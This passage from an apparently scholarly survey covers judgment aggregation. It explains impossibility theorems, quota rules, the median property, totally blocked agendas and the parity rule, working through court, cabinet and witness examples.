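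But on the smallest agenda, with only P, Q, "P and Q" and their negations, replacing systematicity with independence removes the impossibility. Under the intersection rule, the court answers yes to a question if every judge does, and no otherwise. This rule is anonymous and independent, and it always gives a permitted set of answers. List and Pettit asked in a footnote whether their theorem would still hold if only propositions of the same logical form had to be treated the same way. On this agenda it does not, since the intersection rule treats P and Q alike.

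Later theorems therefore needed more propositions. Dietrich and List noted in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (2005) that every earlier theorem either assumed systematicity or applied only to agendas with rich logical connections.

Pauly and van Hees (2006), in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, weakened both disputed axioms, replacing anonymity with the requirement that there be no dictator, and systematicity with independence, which they call locality. They also had to exclude constant rules, which ignore the votes and always return the same judgment set. Such rules are independent but never systematic, because a rule that always accepts P and rejects "not P" treats the two propositions differently.

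Pauly and van Hees consider agendas that contain at least two atomic propositions and the conjunction of any two different ones, each negated or not. With P and Q, that adds "P and not Q", "not P and Q" and "neither P nor Q" to the smallest agenda. The intersection rule fails on this larger agenda. If some people accept P and Q while the others accept P and reject Q, the group accepts P, rejects Q, and also rejects "P and not Q", which is inconsistent. They proved that every non-constant, independent rule fails on such agendas unless it is a dictatorship.

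### Independence for whole judgment sets

Franz Dietrich's *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (2006) shows how the wording of an agenda can affect the result. In its example, a cabinet splits into three equal camps over whether the country can afford a budget deficit (a) and whether to spend more on education (b). One camp accepts both, one accepts only a, and one accepts neither. If the ministers vote on a and b, they accept a and reject b. If they vote instead on a and "a if and only if b", they accept both, which commits them to b. Answers to either agenda determine answers to the other, but a chair who wants to spend more on education can get that result by choosing the second.

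To prevent this, Dietrich applies independence to whole judgment sets, so whether the group adopts a given complete and consistent set depends only on who submitted exactly that set. If the agenda contains two propositions that are not settled by logic alone and are neither equivalent nor each other's negations, every non-constant rule of this kind is a dictatorship. Such an agenda allows at least three judgment sets, and the proof uses three of them, A, B and C.

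The first step shows that if the outcome is B, it is still B after one more person switches to B. Suppose instead that a person switches from A to B and the outcome changes. The new outcome must be A, because only A and B have gained or lost supporters. Now suppose the person submits C instead. B has the same supporters as before the switch, so the outcome must be B. But A has the same supporters as after the switch, so the outcome must also be A, which is a contradiction.

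The next step is to show that if everyone submits the same set, the group must adopt it. Let B be the outcome of an arbitrary profile. The outcome stays B as people switch to B one at a time, so the group adopts B when everyone submits B. Suppose the group did not adopt A when everyone submits A. Only A and B have different supporters in these two unanimous profiles, so the group would adopt B in both. Since B was the outcome of an arbitrary profile, the rule would be constant.

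Finally, we start with everyone at A and move people to B one by one. If the outcome remains A, we move that person on to C before turning to the next. At some point the outcome must change, because otherwise everyone would end up at C and the group would still adopt A. It changes to B, although only one person submits B. No switch by the others can alter this, so that person can impose B. For each other set, the same argument gives a person who can impose it. These must all be the same person, since two people could otherwise impose different sets at once.

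Dietrich's theorem covers almost every agenda, but its condition is very strong. If three voters answer two unrelated questions yes–yes, yes–no and no–yes, separate majority votes give yes–yes. If the second and third voters both change to no–no, the result is no–no, even though the first voter is still the only one to answer yes–yes. The condition therefore excludes separate majority votes on unrelated questions, which involve no paradox. Ordinary independence implies Dietrich's condition only if the agenda is rich enough, for example if each complete judgment set is equivalent to some proposition on it. Pauly and van Hees's agenda for P and Q has this property, because each of its four conjunctions describes one such set.

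### Independence for atomic propositions only

Mongin weakened independence by requiring it only for atomic propositions. A group deciding on "balance the budget or legalize marijuana" should consider what its members think of each part, but full independence prevents this. He also required unanimity for all propositions, including compound ones. On suitable agendas with at least three atomic propositions, only dictatorships satisfy both requirements. One such agenda consists of P, Q, R, "at least one of the three", "all three" and the negations of these five.

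The proof resembles that of Arrow's theorem. Suppose everyone accepts R and rejects "all three", the members of C accept P and reject Q, and everyone else rejects P and accepts Q. By unanimity, the group accepts R and rejects "all three", so if it accepts P it must reject Q. So if C wins for P, it also wins for "not Q". Chains of such steps show that all atomic propositions and their negations have the same winning coalitions. A similar profile, in which everyone rejects R and accepts "at least one of the three", shows that winning coalitions still win when they gain members.

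Add supporters to P one at a time until the group accepts it, and let i be the last person added. The people added before i do not form a winning coalition, and neither do those never added, because everyone else forms one. Suppose those added before i accept only P, i accepts only Q, and those never added accept only R. Everyone accepts "at least one of the three", so the group must accept P, Q or R. It can only accept Q, so i alone is a winning coalition. Every coalition that includes i then wins, which makes i a dictator on the atomic propositions and hence on the whole agenda.

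Unanimity for compound propositions is essential here, because without it an odd group could use the premise method, with P, Q and R as the premises. If three people each accept only one premise, all different, this method rejects all three premises and therefore also "at least one of the three", which everyone accepts. This cannot happen with only two atomic propositions, because if everyone accepts at least one of them, a majority must accept one.

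Mongin blames unanimity for the impossibility. The three people agree on the compound proposition for incompatible reasons, and Mongin calls such agreement spurious. If unanimity, like independence, applies only to atomic propositions, the premise method satisfies both. However, a proposition can be atomic in one logical language and compound in a richer one. Mongin replies that the richer language has its own basic components, and that independence should then apply to those. But a group that follows this advice must agree on a language before it votes, and the choice of language can change the outcome.

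## When majority and quota rules stay consistent

Majority voting produces inconsistent findings in the contract case, but a court of seven could require five votes for every finding instead of four. Whether a higher threshold ensures consistency depends on the agenda and the size of the group. Dietrich and List (2007) give the exact conditions in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*.

### One threshold for every proposition

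Dietrich and List's rules give each proposition a threshold, which may differ from the threshold for its negation. As with graphs, and for the same reasons, these are exactly the anonymous, independent and monotonic rules. Dietrich and List also require that the group sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects each proposition, which keeps the thresholds between 1 and the size of the group. If the rule is also neutral, in the strong sense that covers negations and different profiles, every proposition has the same threshold.

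Quota rules also give people no reason to lie. Under the premise method, by contrast, a judge who thinks there was no breach can prevent a verdict of "liable" by pretending to doubt the contract as well. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if someone can make the group agree with them on some proposition by misreporting their judgments. They note that a rule is immune to this exactly when it is independent and monotonic, as quota rules are.

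Suppose a group of n people accepts every proposition, negated or not, that at least m of them support. Take a minimally inconsistent set of k propositions. Each person has consistent judgments and so rejects at least one of the k, which makes at least n rejections in total. If the group accepted the whole set, each proposition would have at most n − m rejections, for a total of at most k(n − m). So the group can't accept the whole set if k(n − m) < n, or equivalently if m > n(1 − 1/k).

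If k(n − m) is n or more, the group can accept the whole inconsistent set. We give each person one member of the set to reject, so that no member gets more than n − m rejections. Each person can consistently accept the other members, because removing any one member makes the set consistent. Every member then has at least m supporters, so the group accepts them all. The condition is strictest for the largest minimally inconsistent set. If that set has z members, the output is always consistent exactly when m > n(1 − 1/z).

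Completeness requires a threshold m of at most (n + 1)/2. Otherwise, a proposition with m − 1 supporters is rejected, and so is its negation, which has only n − m + 1 supporters.

In the contract case, with the law as a fixed constraint, the largest minimally inconsistent set is "valid", "breach" and "not liable", so z = 3. With seven judges, consistency requires a threshold above 7 × 2/3, or about 4.67, and completeness requires a threshold of at most 4. Suppose the judges vote as follows.

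| | Valid? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | yes | yes | yes |
| Two judges | yes | no | no |
| Two judges | no | yes | no |
| Yes–no totals | 5–2 | 5–2 | 3–4 |
| Threshold 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Threshold 5 | yes | yes | undecided |

With a threshold of 4, the court contradicts itself. With a threshold of 5, it finds a valid contract and a breach but makes no judgment on liability, which follows from those findings. Dietrich and List prove that any uniform quota rule can fail to accept a consequence of its own judgments unless it requires unanimity or z is 2.

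The formula also covers supermajority voting on rankings, which several economists studied in the 1970s. With k alternatives, the longest cycle has k members, so pairwise votes among n voters never produce a cycle if the threshold exceeds n(1 − 1/k). For ten alternatives and 100 voters, this means a threshold of at least 91 votes.

### The median property

A uniform threshold gives complete and consistent results only if it is above n(1 − 1/z) and no greater than (n + 1)/2. If z is 3 or more, no whole number fits for any group of two or more. If z is 2, only (n + 1)/2 fits, so the group must be odd and the rule is majority voting. In an odd group of three or more, majority voting is therefore consistent exactly when no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members. List and Puppe call this condition the median property. It works because any two majorities share a member, who would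 have to accept both propositions in an inconsistent pair.

An agenda about a speed limit passes the test. Its propositions are "the limit should be at least 30", "at least 50" and "at least 70", with their negations. Every inconsistent set of these contains either a proposition and its negation or a pair such as "at least 50" and "not at least 30". If three people favour limits of 30, 50 and 70, majorities accept "at least 30" and "at least 50" and reject "at least 70", so the result is the median proposal, 50.

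Majority voting gives an inconsistent result in List and Puppe's example of a cabinet discussing climate policy. The propositions are "current emissions lead to global warming", "if they do, we should reduce them" and "we should reduce them". One minister accepts all three, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Majorities therefore accept the first two and reject the third, which is inconsistent if a conditional is false exactly when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, as in standard logic.

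Whether majority voting stays consistent can depend on how a set of opinions is divided into questions. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, describe a ranking with possible ties by its "lower contour sets", each containing an alternative and everything ranked no higher than it. The ranking x, y, z has the sets {z}, {y, z} and {x, y, z}. Two sets can belong to the same ranking only if one contains the other, and any collection of nested sets that includes the full set describes a ranking. Every inconsistency therefore comes from a conflict between two sets, so majority voting on the sets always gives a ranking.

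In Condorcet's profile, the three voters have different one-element sets and different two-element sets, so only {x, y, z} gets a majority and the result is a three-way tie. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the rule violates his independence condition. If the two voters who rank x above y switch to the ranking x, y, z and the third switches to y, x, z, no voter's comparison of x and y changes, but the group now ranks x above y. Nehring and Puppe let the reader judge whether this solves Arrow's problem.

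### Different thresholds for different propositions

If the median property fails, a group can still try different thresholds for different propositions. The thresholds for a proposition and its negation must add up to n + 1, so that the group always accepts exactly one of them. The same counting argument shows that the outcome is consistent if, for every minimally inconsistent set, the differences between n and each proposition's threshold add up to less than n.

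In the contract case, let v, b and l be the thresholds for "valid", "breach" and "liable". To stay consistent, the rule must never accept "liable" together with "not valid" or "not breach", so l ≥ v and l ≥ b. It must also never accept "valid", "breach" and "not liable" together, so v + b ≥ n + l. These conditions hold only if all three thresholds equal n. The only consistent quota rule is therefore the intersection rule, with the negation accepted whenever support for a proposition is not unanimous.

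The cabinet also has only one such rule. Under this rule, the cabinet accepts that emissions lead to warming only if every minister does, but it accepts each of the other two propositions if at least one minister does. With the ministers' actual votes, the cabinet would deny that emissions lead to warming but still decide to reduce them. Dietrich and List, whose example of this structure concerns military action, call the rule "a questionable aggregation rule". No thresholds work when "if and only if" replaces "if".

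Consistency here depends heavily on what "if" means. In everyday language, someone can deny that emissions cause warming, deny that they should fall, and also deny that causing warming would be a reason to cut them. On this reading, List and Puppe report, the cabinet can decide on reductions by majority and require three quarters of the votes for each of the other two propositions. The only minimally inconsistent set of three is then the cabinet's own: emissions cause warming, if they do they should fall, and they should not fall. The thresholds for this set add up to more than 2n.

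### When an anonymous rule exists

Nehring and Puppe found a general test for whether a group can have an anonymous, monotonic, independent and unanimous rule. The test is whether there is a *median point*, a complete and consistent judgment set that contains at most one member of each minimally inconsistent set. In the contract case, rejecting everything is a median point, because it includes only "not liable" from the set "valid", "breach" and "not liable".

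The group can use a median point as a default, accepting each proposition in it if at least one person does and every other proposition only if everyone does. The group then never accepts a whole minimally inconsistent set. At most one member of such a set belongs to the default, so if the group accepted the whole set, everyone would accept all the other members and at least one person would accept that one too. That person would accept the whole set, which is impossible.

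Rankings have no median point. The ranking x, y, z contains the first two members of the cycle "x above y", "y above z", "z above x", and every other ranking also contains two members of one of the two cycles.

To show that a median point is also necessary, Nehring and Puppe use *conditional entailment*. A proposition p conditionally entails q if p, perhaps together with other propositions on the agenda, implies q. Formally, p and "not q" are distinct members of the same minimally inconsistent set. The inequality for that set implies that the threshold for q is no higher than the threshold for p. If a chain of such steps leads from p to "not p" and another leads back, the agenda is *blocked*, and both propositions must have the same threshold. That threshold can only be (n + 1)/2, which is not a whole number when n is even.

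Nehring and Puppe prove that anonymous rules of this kind exist for every group size exactly when the agenda is not blocked, or equivalently, when it has a median point. A few blocked agendas allow anonymous rules, but only in groups with an odd number of members. Their example has five issues, and they doubt that such cases matter in practice. In an even group, the same rules would work if one member had an extra vote.

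Suppose nine voters elect a committee from five candidates, and at least three candidates must win. Apart from pairs of a proposition and its negation, the minimally inconsistent sets consist of three rejections. Rejection therefore needs more than two thirds of the votes, so it takes seven votes to reject a candidate and three to elect one. This rule is anonymous, treats all candidates alike and always fills at least three seats. But if the committee is also limited to four members, chains of conditional entailments connect all the propositions, so every monotonic, independent and unanimous rule is a dictatorship.

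### Treating yes and no alike

Rules built on a median point treat yes and no very differently. A median point is enough if neutrality is required only between issues, after relabelling yes and no on some of them where necessary. Nehring and Puppe show that if neutrality must also hold between an issue and its negation, a monotonic rule without a dictator exists only on agendas with the median property. On any other agenda, some minimally inconsistent set has three or more members, and Guilbaud's argument about three questions leads to a dictator.

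Nehring and Puppe call a rule *unbiased* if it treats each proposition and its negation equally, though different questions may follow different rules. For example, a weighted majority vote can give the judge who knows most about contracts extra weight on "valid" and another judge extra weight on "breach". Weakening neutrality in this way hardly helps, because monotonic, independent, unanimous and unbiased rules still require the median property if no single person may decide any question alone.

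Dietrich and List dropped monotonicity in the 2010 version of *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, and found that on most standard agendas every unbiased and independent rule is still a dictatorship. For the court, the proof is short if we also assume unanimity:

- Suppose C wins for "valid". If everyone accepts "breach" and exactly the members of C accept "valid", they are also the only ones who accept "liable", so C wins for "liable". The same profile shows the converse, and the argument for "breach" is the same.
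- Since the rule is unbiased, the negations have these winning coalitions too. For any coalition, therefore, either it or its complement wins, but not both.
- If C and D win, let C accept "valid" and D accept "breach". The group accepts both, so it must accept "liable", and the overlap of C and D wins.

The winning coalitions thus form an ultrafilter, as in Arrow's theorem, and one judge decides everything. Agendas built only from "not" and "if and only if" are an exception to the general result. On these, a group with an odd number of members can accept each proposition that an odd number of them accept. This rule is unbiased but not monotonic.

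### Which constraints a rule preserves

These results start with an agenda and look for rules, whereas Grandi and Endriss, in *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation* (2013), start with a rule and ask which constraints it preserves. They write constraints as logical formulas about the issues, and say that a rule *lifts* a constraint if the rule is collectively rational with respect to that constraint. As with graphs, a rejected issue is recorded as 0.

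Some axioms turn out to be equivalent to lifting all constraints of a certain form.

| Form of constraint | Rules that lift every constraint of this form |
|---|---|
| issue 1 has a fixed answer | unanimous rules, where unanimity covers both yes and no |
| issues 1 and 2 have the same answer | rules that are neutral between issues |
| issues 1 and 2 have opposite answers | rules that satisfy domain-neutrality |
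| any formula | rules that always copy some individual |

The first three rows follow almost directly from the definitions. The rules in the last row always copy one person's answers, though possibly a different person's in each profile, such as the person whose answers differ least from everyone else's in total. They therefore lift every constraint. To see that no other rule does, suppose that some outcome differs from everyone's answers. For each person, pick an issue on which that person disagrees with the outcome, and note the person's answer. Every individual satisfies the constraint "at least one of these answers holds", but the outcome violates it. In the contract case, the majority outcome 110 differs from Judge 1 on breach, from Judge 2 on validity and from Judge 3 on liability. The constraint is "no breach, or no valid contract, or liable", which is the part of the law that the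 majority violated.

Independence, anonymity and monotonicity do not correspond to any form of constraint. If a constraint excludes at least one string, a rule that ignores the votes and always returns an excluded string satisfies all three axioms but violates the constraint. According to the paper's shorter predecessor, this is because a constraint applies to one profile at a time, whereas these axioms compare profiles.

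In an odd group of three or more, majority voting lifts exactly the constraints that can be written as a list of conditions, each naming one or two answers, at least one of which must hold. This is the median property in logical form. Ruling out a minimal forbidden pair of answers means requiring at least one of the two to be false, and larger minimal forbidden sets give conditions with more than two answers. Majority voting therefore lifts "if we build the stadium, we also build the car park", which means "no stadium, or a car park". It does not lift "build at least one of three projects", because three voters may each support a different project, and then every project loses.

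With an odd number of voters n, majority voting is the only quota rule whose outcome satisfies every two-part condition that all the voters satisfy. If q and r are the quotas for two issues, "yes to at least one" requires q + r ≤ n + 1, and "no to at least one" requires q + r ≥ n + 1. The two conditions "yes to one issue implies yes to the other", one in each direction, together require q = r, so both quotas are (n + 1)/2. No quota rule preserves all three-part conditions.

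Rankings contain such conditions, and Grandi and Endriss use this to prove a new impossibility theorem. Suppose an anonymous, independent and monotonic rule for n voters always returns a strict ranking. Each voter accepts at least one of "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x", since rejecting all three would be a cycle. The group is certain to accept at least one only if the three quotas add up to at most n + 2, or one of them is 0. The same holds for the opposite cycle, so if no quota is 0, all six quotas add up to at most 2n + 4. But the quotas for "x above y" and "y above x" add up to n + 1, as do those for each of the other two pairs, so the six quotas add up to 3n + 3. This is more than 2n + 4 when there are two or more voters, so some quota must be 0, and the group always ranks one particular alternative above another, whatever the votes. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result does not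 assume unanimity.

Later work applies the method more widely. *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (2019) identifies a form of constraint that describes exactly the feasible sets that allow a non-dictatorial rule. *Social Choice Methods for Database Aggregation* covers constraints on databases, and Endriss and Grandi use modal logic to express constraints on graphs.

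### Limiting the profiles

A group may also keep majority voting on a difficult agenda if certain combinations of opinions don't occur. In 2003, List proposed one such condition, *unidimensional alignment*. It holds if people can be ordered from left to right so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Supporters may be on the left for one proposition and on the right for another.

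In an odd group, majority voting then gives the judgments of the person in the middle. If that person accepts a proposition, so does everyone on one side, and together they form a majority. The outcome is consistent because it is one person's judgment set, although the person in the middle may differ between profiles.

Suppose one judge accepts "valid", "breach" and "liable", one accepts only "valid", and one accepts none. The judges are aligned in this order, and the court finds a valid contract but no breach or liability. The judges in the original contract case can't be aligned. Judge 2 alone rejects "valid" and so must be at one end, and Judge 1 alone rejects "breach" and so must be at the other. Judge 3 is then in the middle, but only Judge 3 accepts "liable", so its opponents are on both sides.

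Dietrich and List later found weaker conditions. One of them, *value restriction*, requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that nobody accepts together. The group can't accept both, because two majorities always share a member, and that member would have to accept both. For the court, only the set "valid", "breach" and "not liable" needs checking. The strings 111, 100 and 010 each contain a different pair from this set, and 000 contains no pair. Majority voting in an odd-sized court can therefore give an inconsistent result only if all three of those strings occur. The same reasoning shows that a Condorcet cycle on three alternatives requires all three rotations of a ranking, however large the group.

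Restricting the profiles does not always help. Nehring and Puppe consider rankings that are single-peaked on a network. For example, residents might rank possible sites for a clinic, each preferring one site to another whenever the first lies on a shortest path from the resident's favourite site to the second. The group may return any strict ranking of the sites.

If the sites lie along a single road, majority voting in an odd group always gives a ranking. If they lie on a ring road, every monotonic, independent and unanimous rule is a dictatorship. The same is true of any network that stays connected when any one site is removed. If a site has only one neighbour, some of these rules have no overall dictator, but unless the network is a single line, one person alone always decides the comparison between at least two sites. Nehring and Puppe left a few networks open, such as two triangles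 joined by one link. They conjecture that a connected network allows only dictatorships exactly when every site has at least two neighbours.

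## Agendas that force a dictatorship

Quota rules treat everyone alike. A group that gives up anonymity can also use rules that give some members extra votes or a veto, and can do so differently on each question. On some agendas, however, every unanimous and independent rule is a dictatorship.

Whether an agenda forces a dictatorship depends on which of its propositions are linked by conditional entailments. A proposition p conditionally entails q if p and "not q" are distinct members of one minimally inconsistent set, so that p implies q given the other members. "Not q" then conditionally entails "not p", because the same set contains both "not q" and p. An agenda is *totally blocked*, or path-connected, if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other one. Such an agenda therefore has chains from each proposition to its negation and back, whereas a blocked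 agenda needs them for only one proposition.

### Putting the law to the vote

On the court's agenda, with the law as a fixed constraint, "liable" is inconsistent with "not valid" and with "no breach", and "valid", "breach" and "not liable" are jointly inconsistent. Dokow and Holzman list the ten conditional entailments that result, none of which leads from a negative proposition to an affirmative one. A chain of these entailments can lead from "not valid" to "not liable" and then to "no breach", but never to "valid", so the agenda is not totally blocked.

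Now suppose that the judges also vote on the law, as in List and Pettit's version of the case. The fourth proposition, "law" for short, is that the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and a breach. A judge may reject it, so all eight combinations of answers to the other three questions are possible, and each combination settles whether "law" is true. Mongin shows that this agenda is totally blocked. One loop of conditional entailments runs through all eight propositions:

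| From | Given | To |
|---|---|---|
| valid | law, not liable | no breach |
| no breach | not liable | law |
| law | valid, breach | liable |
| liable | law | breach |
| breach | law, not liable | not valid |
| not valid | law | not liable |
| not liable | valid, breach | not law |
| not law | not liable | valid |

The last row completes the cycle, because if the defendant is not liable and the law is false, there must have been both a valid contract and a breach.

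### The theorem with and without monotonicity

In work first circulated in 2002, Nehring and Puppe proved that an agenda is totally blocked if and only if every unanimous, independent and monotonic rule on it is a dictatorship. They defend monotonicity as a natural requirement and doubt that an independent rule without it would be of practical interest.

Dokow and Holzman identified exactly which agendas force a dictatorship under unanimity and independence, the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. For groups of three or more, these are the agendas that are totally blocked and whose feasible set is not *affine*. A feasible set is affine if adding any three of its members modulo 2, position by position, gives a member of the set. Dietrich and List also proved, in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2007), that these two properties of an agenda are sufficient to force a dictatorship.

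The second condition is unnecessary for groups of two, because every unanimous and independent rule for two people is monotonic. If one person supports a proposition, adding the other makes support unanimous, so the rule accepts the proposition.

When the law is on the agenda and the questions are ordered valid, breach, liable, law, the three judges submit 1001, 0101 and 1111. These strings add up to 0011 modulo 2, which means that the law holds and the defendant is liable, although there was neither a valid contract nor a breach. That combination is not feasible, so the feasible set is not affine. A court that votes on the law can therefore satisfy unanimity and independence only by letting one judge decide everything.

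Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows just as quickly. With three alternatives, conditional entailments form a loop from "x above y" to "z above y", "z above x", "y above x", "y above z", "x above z" and back to "x above y". Each step uses transitivity and one further comparison. With more alternatives, every three have such a loop, and the loops overlap, so the agenda is totally blocked. The set of strict rankings is also not affine, because the size of an affine feasible set is always a power of 2, while k alternatives have k! strict rankings, which is never a power of 2 when k is 3 or more.

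Wilson had derived Arrow's theorem from a narrower condition, which requires a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions whose negations also form a minimally inconsistent set. The two opposite cycles on x, y and z are such a pair. The contract agenda that includes the law has no such pair, so Wilson's condition doesn't cover it.

### The logical form of "not affine"

A feasible set is affine if it can be described by a list of parity conditions, each requiring an even or an odd number of yes answers among certain questions. In a five-question example from Dokow and Holzman, the answers to questions 1 and 2 must differ, questions 2, 3 and 4 must receive an even number of yeses, and question 5 can be answered either way. Each of the two conditions halves the number of allowed answer combinations, leaving 8 of 32.

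One can also check the condition on the propositions themselves. An agenda is *even-number negatable* if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates two of its members. Allowing any even number of members to be negated gives the same condition. In the contract case, "valid", "breach" and "not liable" are inconsistent given the law, but "not valid", "no breach" and "not liable" are consistent.

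An agenda is affine exactly when negating two members of a minimally inconsistent set always gives another inconsistent set. When this holds, Dokow and Holzman show that the new set is again minimally inconsistent, so one can repeat the step until it has produced every combination of answers to the same questions with the same parity of yeses. The agenda forbids all of these combinations, which amounts to a parity condition. Every restriction on the agenda arises in this way, so the feasible set is affine.

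Conversely, suppose that S is a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when p and q are both negated. Take three feasible strings: one that differs from S only on p, one that differs only on q, and one that differs only on p and q. Two of the three strings differ from S on p, and these differences cancel in the sum. The same happens on q, so the sum agrees with S everywhere. The sum is therefore infeasible, and the feasible set is not affine.

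Most agendas pass this test. An agenda passes if one of its propositions implies another without being equivalent to it, since p and "not q" are then inconsistent while "not p" and q are consistent. Dokow and Holzman prove that a feasible set is affine exactly when "not" and "if and only if" are enough to express the questions.

### From chains of entailments to a dictator

The proof assumes that the rule is unanimous and independent, that its outcomes are complete and consistent, and that the agenda is totally blocked and even-number negatable. It then shows that the winning coalitions form an ultrafilter, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem. The voters need not be people. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) apply the proof with rival ways of drawing the line between "bald" and "not bald" as the voters.

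If a coalition wins for p, and p conditionally entails q, then the coalition also wins for q. For example, suppose that C wins for "valid" in the step from "valid" to "no breach" in the table above. Suppose also that everyone accepts "law" and "not liable", the members of C accept "valid" and "no breach", and everyone else accepts "not valid" and "breach". The group accepts "valid" because C wins, and "law" and "not liable" by unanimity. It must therefore accept "no breach", which exactly the members of C support, so C wins for "no breach" too. The same construction works for every conditional entailment. The members of C accept everything in the minimally inconsistent set except "not q", and everyone else accepts everything in it except p.

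On a totally blocked agenda, the chains connect all propositions and negations, so independence and unanimity imply systematicity: all propositions and negations have the same winning coalitions. The group must accept exactly one of p and "not p", so for every coalition, either it or its complement wins, but not both.

Winning coalitions also keep winning when they gain members. Take a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when p and q are both negated. Suppose C wins but a larger coalition D containing C loses. Then the people outside D win, and the following profile leads to a contradiction.

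| Individuals | p | q | Other members of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| in C | yes | no | yes |
| in D but not in C | no | no | yes |
| outside D | no | yes | yes |

Each row is consistent, but the group accepts the whole inconsistent set. It accepts p because C supports it, q because everyone outside D does, and the rest by unanimity.

Let C and D be winning coalitions. To show that their overlap is also winning, we need a minimally inconsistent set with at least three members p, q and r. A totally blocked agenda always has one. Otherwise every conditional entailment would be a plain implication, and the chain from a proposition to its negation would make the proposition imply its own negation.

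| Individuals | p | q | r | Other members of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in both C and D | no | yes | yes | yes |
| in C but not in D | yes | no | yes | yes |
| outside C | yes | yes | no | yes |

C supports r, and a coalition that includes D supports q, so the group accepts both. It accepts the other propositions in the set by unanimity, so it must reject p. Only the people in both C and D reject p, so their coalition wins.

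The winning coalitions form an ultrafilter, and therefore a finite group has a dictator. The proof needs even-number negatability only to show that a winning coalition still wins when it gains members, so Nehring and Puppe, who assume monotonicity, can do without it. A theorem that assumes systematicity also doesn't need the chains. Mongin sets out the resulting trade-off, shown below for groups of three or more.

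| Conditions on the rule, besides unanimity | Agendas on which only dictatorships satisfy them |
|---|---|
| independence | totally blocked and even-number negatable |
| independence and monotonicity | totally blocked |
| systematicity | even-number negatable, with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more |
| systematicity and monotonicity | with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more |

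When the law is fixed, the contract agenda meets the conditions in the last two rows but not those in the first two. Dokow and Holzman suggest this may be why List and Pettit resorted to stronger axioms than Arrow's.

### When a chain is missing

If an agenda is not totally blocked, one can always construct a unanimous and independent rule that is not a dictatorship. Dokow and Holzman divide the propositions into two non-empty classes, A and B, so that no conditional entailment leads from A to B. Their construction is easiest to follow with only two people, 1 and 2. (A larger group can use the same rule and ignore everyone else.)

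- If p and "not p" are both in A, person 1 decides between them.
- If both are in B, person 2 decides.
- If p is in A and "not p" is in B, the group accepts p when at least one of the two does, and "not p" only when both do.

Suppose the group accepted every member of a minimally inconsistent set. Persons 1 and 2 have consistent judgments, so each rejects a member of the set, say p and q respectively. These are different propositions, since the group never accepts anything that both reject. The group accepts p against person 1 only if "not p" is in B, and accepts q against person 2 only if q is in A. But q conditionally entails "not p", since p and q belong to the same minimally inconsistent set. So there is a conditional entailment from A to B, which is a contradiction.

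For the court with a fixed law, A contains the three negative propositions and B contains the three affirmative ones. The third case then applies to every question, which gives the intersection rule, under which the court answers yes only if both judges do.

The construction also shows that avoiding a dictator may achieve little. Suppose a club ranks three candidates for president and also votes on an unrelated change to its membership fee. The agenda is no longer totally blocked, because no chain connects the fee with the ranking. But one person still dictates the ranking, so the club can avoid an overall dictator only by letting someone else, or a majority, decide the fee. Nehring and Puppe call some of the rules that escape their theorem "almost dictatorial" for this reason.

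For the court with a fixed law, the unanimous and independent rules are those in which the court says yes to a proposition exactly when every judge in some fixed group does. The profiles used earlier for unbiased rules show that "valid", "breach" and "liable" have the same winning coalitions, and that the overlap of two winning coalitions wins. A winning coalition C also still wins when it grows to D. Suppose the members of C say yes to everything, the others in D accept only "valid", and everyone else says no to everything. The group accepts "liable", because exactly C supports it, so it must also accept "valid", which exactly D supports. The winning coalitions therefore form a filter, and the fixed group is the smallest of them.

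All these rules are oligarchies under the definition that treats a 0 as a definite no, and only the intersection rule is anonymous. If the court may leave questions open, oligarchies also appear on totally blocked agendas, as the next section explains.

Putting the law on the agenda therefore replaces a veto for every judge with a dictatorship, and Mongin prefers to keep it off. But one additional question can force a dictatorship even when the law is fixed. If the court also decides whether at least one of the two premises holds, the judges' possible answers are 0000, 0101, 1001 and 1111. A "no" can now lead to a "yes", since "not valid" implies "breach" if at least one of the premises holds. The agenda is totally blocked and not affine, so only dictatorships remain. The intersection rule fails when one judge accepts only the premise "valid" and another only "breach", because the court then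 rejects both premises but agrees with both judges that at least one of them holds.

### The parity rule

Suppose three witnesses are asked whether Ann was at a party, whether Bob was there, and whether Ann was there if and only if Bob was. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the feasible strings of answers are 001, 010, 100 and 111, which are exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s.

This agenda is totally blocked. Answers to any two of its questions settle the third, so every proposition conditionally entails each answer to the other two questions and, through them, its own negation. But the agenda is also affine, so Dokow and Holzman's theorem does not apply.

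The *parity rule* accepts a proposition when an odd number of people accept it. Here is its result when the witnesses submit the same three strings as the judges in the contract case.

| | Ann there? | Bob there? | Both or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness 1 | yes | no | no |
| Witness 2 | no | yes | no |
| Witness 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Parity rule | no | no | yes |

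The majority result is inconsistent. Under the parity rule, the group rejects the claims that Ann was there and that Bob was there, because each has two supporters, an even number. It accepts "both or neither", which has one supporter, and so concludes that neither was there. This is consistent, although no witness believes it.

The rule works because it adds the strings modulo 2, and an odd number of members of an affine set always add up to a member of the set. It is anonymous, since only the number of supporters matters. In an odd group it is also unanimous, and it is systematic because exactly one of a proposition and its negation has an odd number of supporters. But it is not monotonic, because if Witness 1 comes to believe that Bob was there too, "both or neither" gains a second supporter and the group now rejects it.

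Dokow and Holzman show that on an agenda that is both totally blocked and affine, the only unanimous and independent rules are those that apply the parity rule to a fixed set containing an odd number of people. Anonymity requires this set to be the whole group, so an even group has no anonymous rule of this kind. Monotonicity requires the set to contain only one person, which gives a dictatorship, in agreement with Nehring and Puppe's theorem. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from dictatorship "narrow and unattractive". The description seems fair, since a proposition that only one person in the set accepts will pass, but it will fail if that person persuades one other member.

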